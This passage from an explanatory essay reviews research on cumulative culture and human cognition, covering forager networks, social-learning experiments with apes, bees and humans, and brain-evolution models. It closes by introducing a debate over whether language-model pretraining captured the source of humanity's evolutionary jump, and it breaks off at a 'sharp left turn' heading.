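For most foragers, contact with other groups may have mattered more than the size of their own. Migliano and Vinicius report that hunter-gatherer families move every 16 days on average, ranging from six days among the Ache of South America to 63 days in one Kalahari group. Kinship and friendship link the camps, so a useful idea can travel through a large region even though each camp is tiny. People in such a network can also know more together than any one of them does. Members of one BaYaka population knew 32 medicinal plants between them, but no individual knew them all.

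More contact is not always better, because people stop trying alternatives if everyone hears of the same solution at once. But completely separate groups develop different ideas and easily lose them. Migliano and Vinicius argue that small camps with frequent movement between them avoid both problems. They cite a simulation based on real hunter-gatherer networks in which this arrangement made it much quicker to combine separate discoveries into something new.

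The benefit of contact could be very large. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, the number of tools rises with the square of the population for most kinds of invention, and with its fourth power for tools that combine earlier ones. Two equal groups that merged would eventually have four times as many ordinary inventions as either had alone, and 16 times as many combinations. This effect is far stronger than the logarithmic one in Henrich's formula, although that formula measures skill rather than the number of tools. *Greater than the sum of its parts* assumes that larger populations invent more and lose less, so its exact figures should not be taken too seriously.

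Contact may be most valuable when numbers fall. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* simulated central African foragers over the past 120,000 years, as climate change made the region more or less habitable. Larger populations generally had more complex culture (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47), and the link was stronger when distant groups copied one another more often. When the region was less habitable, foragers could still keep useful knowledge as long as they adopted it from distant groups at least as fast as they lost it.

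A group's own needs may not be enough to produce an invention. When the Khanty of Siberia began pulling their sledges with snowmobiles, the traditional design could not take the strain. One man made a stronger version by borrowing features from Russian horse-drawn sledges, and other communities copied it. Australians also went without the bow for 50,000 years. Henrich and colleagues find it more likely that they lacked contact with people who had one than that nobody there ever needed it.

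Chimpanzees show a hint of the same pattern. Henrich and colleagues cite a study by Johan Lind and Patrik Lindenfors in which groups with more females had more traditions, while the number of males made no difference. Females, unlike males, move between communities, so they may bring new habits with them. But they also use tools more often than males do and are the main models for their young, which could produce the same result without migration.

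### Cause and effect

Even a perfect correlation between population size and technology would not show that population size drives technology, because better tools produce more food, which supports more people. The most informative cases are therefore those in which something other than technology changed the number of people or their contacts, as rising seas did in Tasmania and disease did in Greenland.

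Population size is probably both a cause and an effect of technology. The Polar Inuit seem to be an example of both, because losing people led them to lose their kayaks, and their population grew again once they had kayaks back. When population and technology are both growing, they can reinforce each other. A better climate or a new source of food could start that process without any change in the brain.

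Henrich suggests that differences between Neanderthal and modern human technology might also result from the size and sociability of their groups. His formula is equally consistent with a difference in cognition, because the ratio α/β depends on how well people learn as well as on how hard the skill is. A mental change that lowered the ratio from 8 to 7 would reduce the number of learners needed from 1,670 to 620, the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7. Henrich assumes that learning ability is the same in all human groups. That assumption is safe when he compares Tasmanians with Australians, but much less safe for Neanderthals or the hominins of 600,000 years ago.

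## What apes, bees and laboratory groups show about copying and understanding

Henrich's formula includes learning ability. Nobody can measure how well *Homo erectus* or Neanderthals learned, but researchers can compare living people with other animals. If humans and chimpanzees share an ability, their last common ancestor probably had it, so it cannot by itself explain why only one of the two lineages built cities. Experiments on people alone address the dispute between Pinker and supporters of the cultural view over whether people must understand a technique to improve it.

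### Apes and young children

In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing two quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a solution the experimenter had demonstrated or following a pointing finger. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68 percent of the time, and the orangutans 59 percent. On the social tests, the children were right about 74 percent of the time and both kinds of ape about 35 percent.

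The result suggests that young children are unusually good at learning from others, and that adults understand the physical world so much better than apes do partly because they have spent years using that skill. If humans were simply cleverer than other apes in every way, the children should have done better on both kinds of test. But the comparison was not quite even. The experimenters were human, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children had also spent more than two years among people who pointed things out to them, and Heyes would say that much of their social skill came from this.

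Supporters of the cultural view often cite results like these. But an inherited capacity for social learning would itself be a cognitive change, so they and Pinker disagree largely about which mental ability changed.

Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested whether groups could build on what their members discovered. They gave a puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and three- to four-year-old children. The box had three stages, each with a better reward than the last: sliding a door, pressing a button so the door could slide farther, and turning a dial so it could slide farther still. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and four more had reached the second. None of the capuchins reached the last stage in 53 hours. The children had two and a half hours, and in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the last stage.

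The children told one another what to do, copied one another's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won. Those who received more of this help got further with the box. Dean and colleagues saw little or no such behaviour among the chimpanzees and capuchins, which suggests that accumulation depends on several social abilities, not just copying. The link between help and success among the children is weaker evidence, because children close to solving the box may attract more help.

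### Shared intentionality

Tomasello originally thought that the ratchet effect depended on imitation. On this view, apes notice what others achieve and find their own way of achieving it, while humans copy the method. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, which he wrote with Cathal O'Madagain, abandons this explanation. Later research showed that chimpanzees can learn techniques such as nut-cracking from one another, yet there is no reliable evidence that their techniques build up over generations as human ones do.

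The paper attributes the difference to shared intentionality, people's skills and motivation for coordinating around joint goals, joint attention and shared knowledge. Two people carrying a log together, for example, each know that they are doing it together and adjust to each other's movements. Babies begin to point things out and share attention by the end of their first year.

To explain why apes' culture does not accumulate, O'Madagain and Tomasello cite experiments by Daniel Haun and colleagues. Chimpanzees that already knew one way to solve a problem kept using it after watching three others solve it differently, even when the other way would have brought a larger reward, whereas children switched. In a group of animals that behave like these chimpanzees, the first workable solution spreads to all those without one, and none of them later adopts a better solution.

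Teaching can break this deadlock, because an expert can push someone who already has a method to adopt a better one. Hominins who could catch large prey only by working together would have had good reason to teach, since each needed competent partners. O'Madagain and Tomasello think this began in the Middle Pleistocene. They find the evidence for cooperative foraging especially clear for *Homo heidelbergensis*, about 400,000 years ago.

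The deadlock explains well how a species could copy without accumulating anything. The emphasis on teaching is less convincing, because BaYaka children learn many skills with little deliberate instruction. A willingness to abandon a familiar method for a better one might be enough for improvements to accumulate. But in one of Haun's experiments, children gave up a method that worked for one that worked no better, apparently to fit in. People who switch for this reason can spread a pointless habit as easily as an improvement.

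### Whether apes copy techniques

Tomasello's revised view assumes that apes can copy techniques, but Claudio Tennie and colleagues doubt it. They argue that apes individually reinvent their tool use within a "zone of latent solutions", the range of techniques that members of a species can work out for themselves. Other apes can still make reinvention more likely. A young chimpanzee that sits beside its mother while she cracks nuts may learn that nuts contain food and that stones are involved in getting it out, then discover the hammering by itself. Neighboring groups could therefore have different traditions even if no ape ever copied another's technique.

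The main evidence comes from captive apes. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* that chimpanzees without relevant experience have invented nut-cracking and a way of scooping algae from water, which researchers had widely regarded as traditions that apes must copy. In *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, five chimpanzees tested alone invented part of a sequence for modifying a tool, and some members of a group without a trained demonstrator eventually discovered the whole sequence.

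Stone tools seem to be beyond what chimpanzees can invent or copy. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, researchers tried six ways of helping four chimpanzees to learn, and none worked. That supports Tennie, but four adults are a very small sample, and they had to learn from humans. A bonobo raised by people did learn to make simple flakes like those of early hominins.

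The evidence from wild chimpanzees is also disputed. Researchers left nuts and stones for a community that did not crack nuts, although some of its neighbors did. About 20 chimpanzees made roughly 100 visits over more than a year, and none cracked a nut. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees have to copy the technique. Critics replied that these chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts, and the experiment never included a skilled chimpanzee for them to copy.

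Van Leeuwen and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid both problems. They studied 66 chimpanzees in two groups, living in large forested enclosures at a sanctuary in Zambia. Each group had a box that dispensed peanuts. To get them, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, drop the ball into a hole in the drawer and let the drawer close. For three months, each box was left with about 75 balls around it. The chimpanzees tried hard to get the peanuts, and each group once broke off the lid, but no chimpanzee worked the drawer. After another eight months, the researchers still found no balls inside the boxes.

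They then trained one female from each group and let the rest of her group watch. Within two months, 14 of the watching chimpanzees had learned to work the box. All 14 had been close by for at least nine successful attempts, and chimpanzees that had seen more successes generally learned sooner. Many never learned, including one that had been close by for 406 successes.

This is strong evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others what they would be unlikely to invent. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think the chimpanzees probably copied the technique, but accept that the animals may have learned only that the balls and the drawer mattered, and then worked out the rest. Thieves took much of the footage of the early attempts, so the evidence for how hard the chimpanzees had tried depends partly on the researchers' memories.

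### What the bumblebees learned

On the same day in March 2024, Bridges, Royka and colleagues published a similar result for bumblebees in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. The bees were given a small box with a rotating lid. To reach sugar solution, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward, and then push a red tab. Three colonies without a trained bee had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, and no bee opened one. Even the trained bees learned only after the researchers temporarily put a reward under the blue tab.

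Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for at most about 13 hours. Five of them learned to open the box, although nobody had rewarded them for pushing the blue tab.

The bees that learned may not have needed to imitate anything. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, while others squeezed between them in one continuous movement. Five of the ten bees paired with squeezers learned, and none of the five paired with the other demonstrators did. If the technique made no difference, all five successes would fall among the squeezers' partners about 8 percent of the time, so this could be chance. But the technique could plausibly matter, because a bee that follows a squeezer closely makes much the same movement itself and reaches the sugar soon afterwards, which lets it associate the movement with the sugar.

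These experiments weaken the idea that humans came to dominate the planet because only they could learn things they could not invent. If a bumblebee can do that with a simple box, the ability does not necessarily require much intelligence, and it does not lead to cumulative culture by itself. Bumblebees in temperate regions would have trouble accumulating knowledge however well they learned, because their colonies usually die within a year and the young queens that survive have little chance to learn from experienced workers.

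However, neither experiment shows cumulative culture in animals. Humans designed the boxes, worked out the solutions and trained the first animals to use them. The chimpanzees and bees then learned one finished technique, and the experiments did not test whether later animals could improve on it. Human children can learn a technique that took many generations to develop, and some later add to it.

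### Open-ended culture and long sequences

Thomas Morgan, an anthropologist, and Marcus Feldman, a biologist, accept that animal cultures can be cumulative. But they argue that human culture is special because it is open-ended, meaning that there is no obvious limit to the kinds of things it can include.

Homing pigeons illustrate the distinction. Bridges and colleagues recount that pairs of pigeons found increasingly efficient routes home when researchers kept replacing one member of each pair with a newcomer. Each new pair kept the good parts of the old route and improved on it, so in a sense the route was cumulative. But once the birds fly in a nearly straight line, there is little left to improve. People who improve a path may also develop new things around it, such as paving, carts to use on it and laws about who may cross it.

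Open-endedness describes the difference well but does not explain it. Morgan and Feldman suspect that the difference has a cognitive basis: other animals have trouble imagining long sequences of actions in which some steps only prepare for others. Making breakfast, for example, involves several such sequences, and the cook has to remember the purpose of each. If they are right, a change in the mind removed the limits on culture. Hominins made much the same hand-axes for a million years, which suggests that this change, or whatever else removed the limits, came well after the first stone tools.

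Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind present a more detailed theory about sequences in their 2023 book *The Human Evolutionary Transition*. Planer and Tennie (2025) explain the reasoning in *Magnus Enquist et al.'s The Human Evolutionary Transition*. An animal that can perform *m* actions and needs a particular sequence of *l* of them may have to try as many as *m*<sup>*l*</sup> sequences. With ten possible actions, finding a sequence of three could take 1,000 attempts. The chimpanzees' peanut box required about five actions, so on the same assumptions it could have taken 100,000 attempts. Watching a skilled chimpanzee cuts out most of that search.

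Animals do learn some long sequences of actions, and Enquist and colleagues think they do it by association, with help from instinct and circumstances. A chimpanzee that finds an open termite mound and eats the termites learns to value the opening. It can then learn to make an opening itself, and so learn the sequence one step at a time, backwards from the reward. Adult meerkats help their young learn in a similar way by bringing them scorpions with the stings removed.

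On this theory, humans inherited small improvements in how they represent sequences and how readily they learn new ways of thinking. Long childhoods among helpful adults made these improvements useful. Cultural evolution then produced most of what people regard as human intelligence, including planning and reasoning with mental models. The theory therefore requires a fairly modest genetic change.

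In 2023 Lind, Ghirlanda, Enquist and colleagues reported a direct test of memory for sequences. Bonobos saw two images one after the other and had to tell one order from the reverse. They had not learned to do this after more than 2,000 trials, whereas people learned almost immediately. The finding that trained chimpanzees are good at recalling flashed digits is consistent with this, because they saw all the digits at once. The chimpanzees with the peanut box did learn a sequence of actions, but at each step they could see whether they had a ball and whether the drawer was open, which may have reminded them what to do next.

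Planer and Tennie like the theory's focus on sequences but have several objections. Some songbirds spontaneously copy strings of sounds that they would not otherwise produce, so an ability to copy sequences can evolve biologically. Baboons that hear recordings of other baboons quarreling seem to take account of both family and rank, which is hard to explain by simple association. The dates are also a problem, because hominins probably began to share childcare around the time of *Homo erectus*, but Planer and Tennie see few or no clear signs of cumulative culture until about 800,000 years ago or later. If long, well-supported childhoods were what cumulative culture needed, the theory's supporters have to explain a delay of perhaps a million years.

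### The wheel experiments

The comparisons with animals do not show how much people understand of what they copy. To find out, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) asked 140 French university students to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a movable weight. The students worked in chains of five, and each student had five attempts. In half of the chains, students received only the previous student's last two arrangements of the weights and the speed each produced.

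In those chains, the wheels got faster from one student to the next. On their last attempts, the first students' wheels averaged about 124 meters an hour and the fifth students' wheels about 146, while the fastest possible wheel reached about 154. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5. So the fifth students had much better wheels but did not seem to understand them any better.

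In the other chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. This did not make the wheels improve noticeably faster, probably because few theories were complete. A wheel rolls faster if its weights are close to the hub, and it starts faster if more of its weight is high up and on the downhill side. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both principles. Students who learned about one principle from a theory tended to understand the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying the kinds of wheel that would have revealed it.

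This is what Boyd, Richerson and Henrich would expect. But in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the Lyon psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues point out a possible flaw in the test of understanding. Students could answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels, and this answer was always wrong. Students who expected all three answers to be equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time, which could have hidden what they knew.

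Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). They built a similar wheel, wrote two longer tests without the misleading option and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time understanding increased along with speed. They concluded that technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, is important for improving technology. That would support Pinker's side, but a rise in both does not show that understanding made the wheels faster. Inheriting a good wheel may also help people understand it.

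A third team, in Gothenburg, obtained both results in one experiment. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, tested 90 people in 18 chains. Scores on the ten-pair test were unrelated to how fast people's wheels were, even without the "no difference" option. But people with faster wheels wrote better theories, and the theories improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test was a poor measure because people had practiced building wheels, not comparing pictures of them. That criticism is reasonable, but the theories are an imperfect measure too, since everyone after the first generation could copy from somebody else's theory.

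The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, say they claimed only that technology can improve without people understanding it better, not that reasoning plays no role. They also point out that experiments on cumulative culture use relatively simple tasks, so people can probably learn more from looking at the objects involved than they could from looking at most real tools. On the other side, *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* argues that people need some causal understanding even to copy how somebody uses a tool. If so, experiments that compare copying with understanding compare things that normally occur together.

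### Removing causes altogether

A better way to find out what reasoning contributes is to give people a task where it can't help. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex did this in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, with 900 people in chains of five. One group adjusted a wheel on a screen and watched it roll. A second group adjusted four sliders that followed the same rules as the wheel, but didn't know that a wheel was involved. For a third group, the computer assigned a payoff to each of the 20,736 possible slider settings at random, so people could only try settings, keep the good ones and pass them on.

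Even in the third group, average payoffs rose by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first of two experiments and 1.0 pence in the second, where a single attempt could earn at most 40 pence in either experiment. Keeping lucky discoveries was therefore enough to produce improvement. But when there were rules to discover, people earned on average about 11 pence more per attempt in the first experiment and 4 pence more in the second.

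Part of the 11-pence advantage arose because people like to start with symmetrical settings, which happened to work well with the original wheel. The researchers designed the second experiment to remove this head start, and reasoning still helped, though mainly in the first three generations. After that, rough ideas about what worked were less useful for finding the few remaining improvements. People who could see the wheel did no better than people who had only the sliders, which counts against Osiurak's view that improving tools depends on a special kind of reasoning about physical objects.

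These experiments are the best evidence so far on this dispute, and they partly support both sides. Technology can improve without causal understanding, but understanding makes it improve faster, at least at first. People in the third group also saw an exact score after every attempt, an advantage that toolmakers often lack. A cook who leaves out the ash, for example, gets no such score. Even with this help, the third group had to compare the scores and decide which settings to keep.

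The task also involved improving something that already existed. Saral and colleagues accept that inventing a new kind of tool, or combining ideas from different fields, may take more reasoning than adjusting four sliders. In a computer game that Derex and Boyd (2015) describe in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, reasoning played an important part in people's innovations, although groups made more complex objects than any one person could make alone.

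### What Hadza bow makers know

University students adjusting a wheel for half an hour are a poor substitute for people who rely on their tools for food. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood therefore interviewed skilled bow makers among the Hadza, who hunt with bows. A bow maker has to compromise, because a change that improves one aspect of a bow often makes another worse. For instance, a new bowstring might make the arrow faster but increase the bow's vibration. The researchers asked the bow makers about such trade-offs and compared their answers with engineering tests.

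The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their choices seemed to follow custom. SpaceWar's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* reports that Hadza boys start making bows as young as three by imitating their elders, and that hunters make better bows as they age. But the older men knew no more than the younger ones about why bows work, and there was no sign that the men who knew more made better bows.

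This supports the cultural view more directly than the wheel experiments do, because it concerns a complex tool that people depend on. But interviews probably underestimate what the bow makers know, since a craftsman may feel that a bow is wrong without being able to explain why. The bow makers also understood a good deal, and partial understanding may be enough to make a small improvement. And as with the ash in ground maize, the people who first developed the design may have understood it better than those who now copy it.

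## Whether the shares of culture and cognition can be separated

In the slider experiments, researchers could measure what reasoning added because one group had a task where reasoning was useless. Nobody can rerun human evolution without culture, or with an ape's brain. Even someone who knew everything about the past might still be unable to say how much of humanity's capability came from culture.

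An example with invented numbers shows why the shares of culture and cognition are hard to separate. Suppose a species starts with a capability of 1, which rises to 2 if it gains either a human brain or accumulated culture alone, and to 100 if it gains both.

| | No accumulated culture | Accumulated culture |
|---|---|---|
| **Ape's brain** | 1 | 2 |
| **Human brain** | 2 | 100 |

Suppose capability is 1 with neither cause, 2 with either the brain change or culture alone, and 100 with both, for a total gain of 99. If the brain changes first, culture then raises capability from 2 to 100 and gets credit for 98 points. If culture comes first, it gets credit for only 1. The credit depends on the order because 97 of the points appear only when both causes are present, so they can't be credited to either one alone. Splitting those points equally would give each cause a total of 49.5, but that is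 only a convention, and it would give the same answer whichever cause came first.

Shares make sense when the effects of causes add up. If a human brain always added 40 points and culture always added 59, the order in which they were added would not matter. Humans seem much closer to the first toy example, where removing either cause loses 98 points. Franklin's men starved because they lacked local knowledge, and a chimpanzee could not have used that knowledge. Supporters of each view can therefore truthfully say that nearly everything depends on the cause they favor.

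### Questions that do have answers

We can still ask which cause changed first, which one varied during a particular period, and which one sets the pace of change now. In *Expanding the Causal Menu*, the philosophers Planer and Pain separate such questions by starting from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in at least some circumstances. Oxygen and striking a match both cause a fire by this standard, but the oxygen was there all along, and only the match changed just before the fire started. Planer and Pain call the match an actual difference maker and the oxygen a potential one.

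Some causes also allow fine control. To light a gas stove, a cook turns a knob and strikes a match. Both determine whether there is a flame, but only the knob sets its height. Planer and Pain call a cause like the knob "specific".

They then apply these ideas to behavioral modernity, using a very simplified history.

| Years ago | Inherited cognition | Population density | Risk of food shortage | Modern behavior |
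|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | Present | Low | Low | Absent |
| 200,000 | Present | Medium | Medium | Partly present |
| 150,000 | Present | Medium | Low | Absent |
| 100,000 | Present | Medium | Medium | Partly present |
| 50,000 | Present | High | High | Fully present |

Planer and Pain describe a possible history, which they stress is an illustration and not one they are defending. In it, cognition is a necessary background condition for modern behavior. Population density makes some difference, but it stays the same when modern behavior disappears 150,000 years ago. Risk rises and falls with modern behavior at every step, so it is the factor that controls how much modern behavior appears.

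Their more useful argument is that if modern behavior really came and went, an inherited mental ability cannot explain the pattern by itself. Like Sterelny, they think such an ability is very unlikely to vanish and return. They leave open the possibility that it improved at some point and contributed along with other causes.

Sterelny, whom Planer and Pain quote, thinks that a genetic change that was necessary but not sufficient would be of little interest, because attention would shift to whatever else was needed. But how much such a change explains depends on the question. Oxygen is a poor explanation of why a fire started tonight, but a good explanation of why wood burns on Earth and not on the Moon. Similarly, inherited cognition does little to explain why people built cities 6,000 years ago and not 20,000 years ago, but it is a large part of why people built them and chimpanzees did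 not.

The shares are easiest to separate in recent history. Since industrialization began, knowledge and institutions have changed far more than inherited abilities, so culture now determines how fast human capability grows, though that growth still depends on human brains. The shares are hardest to separate in the Middle Pleistocene, when brains were growing, tools were becoming more complex, and each change was probably contributing to the other.

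### How genes and culture change each other

Cooking is an example of gene-culture coevolution. It softens food and makes it easier to digest, so people who cook lose little by having weaker jaws, smaller teeth and shorter guts. These take less energy to grow and maintain, so natural selection can favor them. But people with shorter guts do badly on raw food, so they depend more on knowing how to make and keep a fire. Anyone who is good at learning such skills then has an advantage, and genes that help people learn can spread. Henrich explains human running in a similar way. Once people could carry water and track animals, chasing prey over long distances became worthwhile, and natural selection favored feet with springy arches.

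Stored knowledge could have enlarged the brain by the same kind of process. A big brain uses a lot of energy, which is wasted if there is nothing useful to learn. But in a group that already knows a great deal, a child with a slightly larger brain can learn more and is more likely to survive. If the survivors also add to what the group knows, their children have even more to learn.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) describes a computer simulation of this feedback. The simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals that learned only by themselves, and it ran for 200,000 generations, roughly the time since the split from chimpanzees. Individuals inherited a brain size, which limited how much they could know, and a tendency to learn from others. Without knowledge, an individual's chance of dying before it could reproduce rose with the square of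 its brain size, from 25 percent at size 50 to 100 percent at size 100. Knowledge lowered this risk and let groups grow larger.

In most simulation runs, individuals went on learning mainly on their own. In a few, brain size and knowledge began to reinforce each other. Larger brains evolved at first because they helped individuals work things out alone. Once there was enough knowledge to make copying worthwhile, natural selection favored individuals that learned from others, and the growing stock of knowledge then favored still larger brains. Culture counted as cumulative if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1 percent chance of acquiring the average amount of knowledge alone.

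The most important condition was accurate copying. Populations that started without social learning had to copy almost perfectly for culture to take off, while those that started with it needed an accuracy of about 85 percent. The researchers set the accuracy in each run, so the simulation does not explain how accurate copying arose. They say that accuracy partly represents mental abilities, such as imitating others and understanding their thoughts, and they suspect that genes or culture would have improved copying if the simulation had allowed it.

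The simulated species resemble real ones in some ways. Among those that learned mainly from others, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in living primates. The match was much worse for brain size and length of youth, at 0.17 compared with 0.61, although the two figures measure youth differently. These comparisons show that the feedback is possible, but other processes could produce the same patterns. *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* notes that the feedback could be driven by almost any skill that is mentally demanding, requires accurate copying and helps people reproduce, such as toolmaking or political scheming. Because so many skills qualify, the idea is easy to combine with other theories of brain evolution but hard to test against them.

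### What the energy model's percentages mean

Another model, in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018), produced a combination of 60 percent ecological challenges, 30 percent cooperative ones and 10 percent competition between groups. These percentages describe the mix of challenges in the model. They don't show that the environment deserves 60 percent of the credit for the human brain, which would be the kind of share that the toy example rules out.

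González-Forero and Gardner's model follows females who divide their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain uses a lot of energy, but it learns skills that bring in more. Females use these skills to look for food alone, work with a partner, compete against another individual, or compete with a partner against another pair. The researchers based the brain's energy use on measurements of real people, then searched for the mixture of challenges that produced adults with the right brain and body size. For *Homo sapiens*, the best match had females facing nature alone in 60 percent of challenges and with a partner in 30 percent.

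The percentages therefore describe how individuals spend their effort. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills instead of growing a bigger brain, so the 30 percent can't be cooperation's share of the credit for larger brains. The best match for Neanderthals had less cooperation, at 20 percent, and slightly larger brains.

Culture is not assigned a percentage in the model, but it may affect how much an individual gains from learning more. In the model, brains and bodies of human size evolved only if each new skill kept bringing in a good deal of extra energy, without the benefits leveling off quickly. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that accumulated culture could have kept the benefits high, because young people would always have had something else worth learning. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, the anthropologist McElreath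 (2018) called this connection speculative because the model does not simulate culture. He also noted that some results are sensitive to details, such as how skill affects reproduction.

González-Forero has since revised the model to follow evolution step by step instead of calculating only its endpoint. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), brains reach human size only with both a difficult environment and lasting benefits from learning, which he calls "seemingly cumulative culture". As in the toy example, the full effect needs both conditions, but here a difficult environment has a large effect alone. Without those lasting benefits, simulated *Homo erectus* still evolves a brain of about 1,000 grams, compared with about 1,300 for *Homo sapiens*.

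In the revised model, natural selection directly favored only the number of mature egg follicles in the ovaries, not larger brains. Brains grew because, under the right conditions, mutations that enlarged the brain also tended to increase the number of follicles. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) therefore describes the size of the human brain as a by-product, though one that still helps individuals get food.

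This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions about survival and fertility. In the model, everyone of a given age has the same chance of surviving, and fertility depends directly only on follicles, so intelligence can't help a forager escape a predator or live through a famine. It presumably could help real foragers do both. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accept that later versions might include such effects.

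In the revised model, the benefits of learning become long-lasting after *Homo erectus* but before *Homo heidelbergensis*, which agrees fairly well with Paige and Perreault's date for the start of cumulative culture. But the researchers chose the mixtures of challenges to reproduce adult brain and body sizes, so matching those sizes doesn't independently test the model. The timing is also wrong in places. Simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size about 1.1 million years after starting from a brain like that of *Homo habilis*, far earlier than the fossils suggest.

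### Heyes's cognitive gadgets

Both models treat the brain and culture as separate things that affect each other. But in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) argues that much of human cognition is itself cultural. In her view, culture provides "not only the grist but also the mills" of the mind, meaning ways of thinking as well as things to think about.

Reading is Heyes's clearest example. Skilled readers rely on specialized brain mechanisms, but writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have built those mechanisms. Children develop them because other people teach them to read. She calls such mechanisms cognitive gadgets and argues that imitation and mind-reading, the ability to work out what others think and feel, develop in a similar way.

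To imitate, a child has to turn the sight of someone else's movement into a movement of its own. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* explains how, in Heyes's account, children can learn to do this without a special inherited ability, by linking what a movement looks like with what it takes to perform it. A baby that watches its own hand close can connect the sight with the action, and an adult who copies a baby's smile provides the same connection for a movement the baby can't see itself make. Mind-reading would come from years of conversation about why people do things, first with parents and later with friends. Heyes reaches no firm conclusion about language, which is outside her specialty.

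To tell inherited abilities from learned ones, Heyes asks whether children's surroundings contain enough information to explain what they can do. If the information is missing, genes must supply it. If it is there, children may have learned the ability, and researchers can check whether children with more opportunity to learn become better at it. The test is sensible, but it is much more decisive when the information is missing, because children could inherit an ability that their surroundings could also have taught them.

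A commentary published with Heyes's article, *Cognitive gadgets* (2019), accuses her of choosing evidence selectively and judging the two sides by different standards. It brings up the heritability of imitation and mind-reading and the relevance of twin studies. If identical twins are more alike in these abilities than fraternal twins, genes probably contribute to the differences between people. But that would not refute Heyes, because genes also affect how well people read, and nobody inherits a mechanism that evolved for reading. The commentary's call for a less either-or approach seems reasonable, since a child could inherit a rough ability to imitate and improve it through practice with adults.

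The philosopher Rachael Brown, in *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, challenges the idea that cognitive gadgets could evolve quickly and in useful directions. A new arrowhead is easy to try out and discard, but mind-reading takes a child many years to develop and much other learning depends on it, so a change to it would be riskier and the benefits harder to notice.

The evidence is also weak for the opposing view, held by many researchers, that humans evolved special mental abilities for acquiring culture. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* argues that most of the research they cite does not directly examine cognition. Mathematical models show when copying would be useful, and experiments show that adults and infants copy others, but neither shows whether the abilities involved are inherited or learned.

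If Heyes is even partly right, a human brain without culture would be friendly, attentive and good at learning, but might never have learned to imitate or to think about other minds. Some changes in cognition would then also be changes in culture, and could disappear when a population shrank. Planer and Pain recognize this, and apply their argument about abilities that come and go only to inherited ones. But according to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, Heyes holds that small changes to ape-like cognition were needed to start the process, so the first step could still have been genetic.

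### Why the first cause is hard to see

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks we can learn very little about that first step by comparing living humans with living apes, as people often do. Humans have evolved for some ten thousand generations in conditions that culture helped create, and natural selection would have strengthened any trait that was useful in a cultural species, whatever had started the process. Children are far better than chimpanzees at learning from others, for instance, but selection could have widened that gap even if something other than better social learning started the process.

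Kulveit compares human evolution to that of dogs. Chihuahuas are much more loyal and harmless than wolves, but their ancestors need not have stood out among wolves for those qualities. Living with humans selected for them in later generations. Similarly, ancestral humans might have started with fire, better cooperation or a simple form of symbolic communication, and become exceptional learners only afterwards. Any of these beginnings could have led to people much like those alive today.

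Pinker, on one side, can't infer from people's present talent for causal reasoning that reasoning came first, and Tomasello, on the other, can't infer from toddlers' behavior that shared intentionality did. Planer and Pain suspect that theories that one thing "made us human", such as fire, weapons or lasting bonds between couples, are really claims about what first set humans apart from other apes. They add that there may never have been a single first difference, since the two lineages could already have differed in several important ways.

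Kulveit's argument is strongest against evidence from living people and animals. Dated evidence can sometimes show which change came first. Herding came before the spread of genes for digesting milk, and the first known stone tools came before any visible growth in the brain. But imitation, mind-reading and trust in teachers don't fossilize, and geneticists can't yet identify or date the DNA changes that would have affected them.

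## Whether language-model pretraining has captured the source of the jump

Kulveit made his point about first causes in a dispute over AI. Some researchers expect AI systems to make a jump like the human one, citing human evolution as their main example. Others reply that humans jumped because they began to accumulate culture, and that language models have already absorbed this culture in pretraining.

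### The sharp left turn

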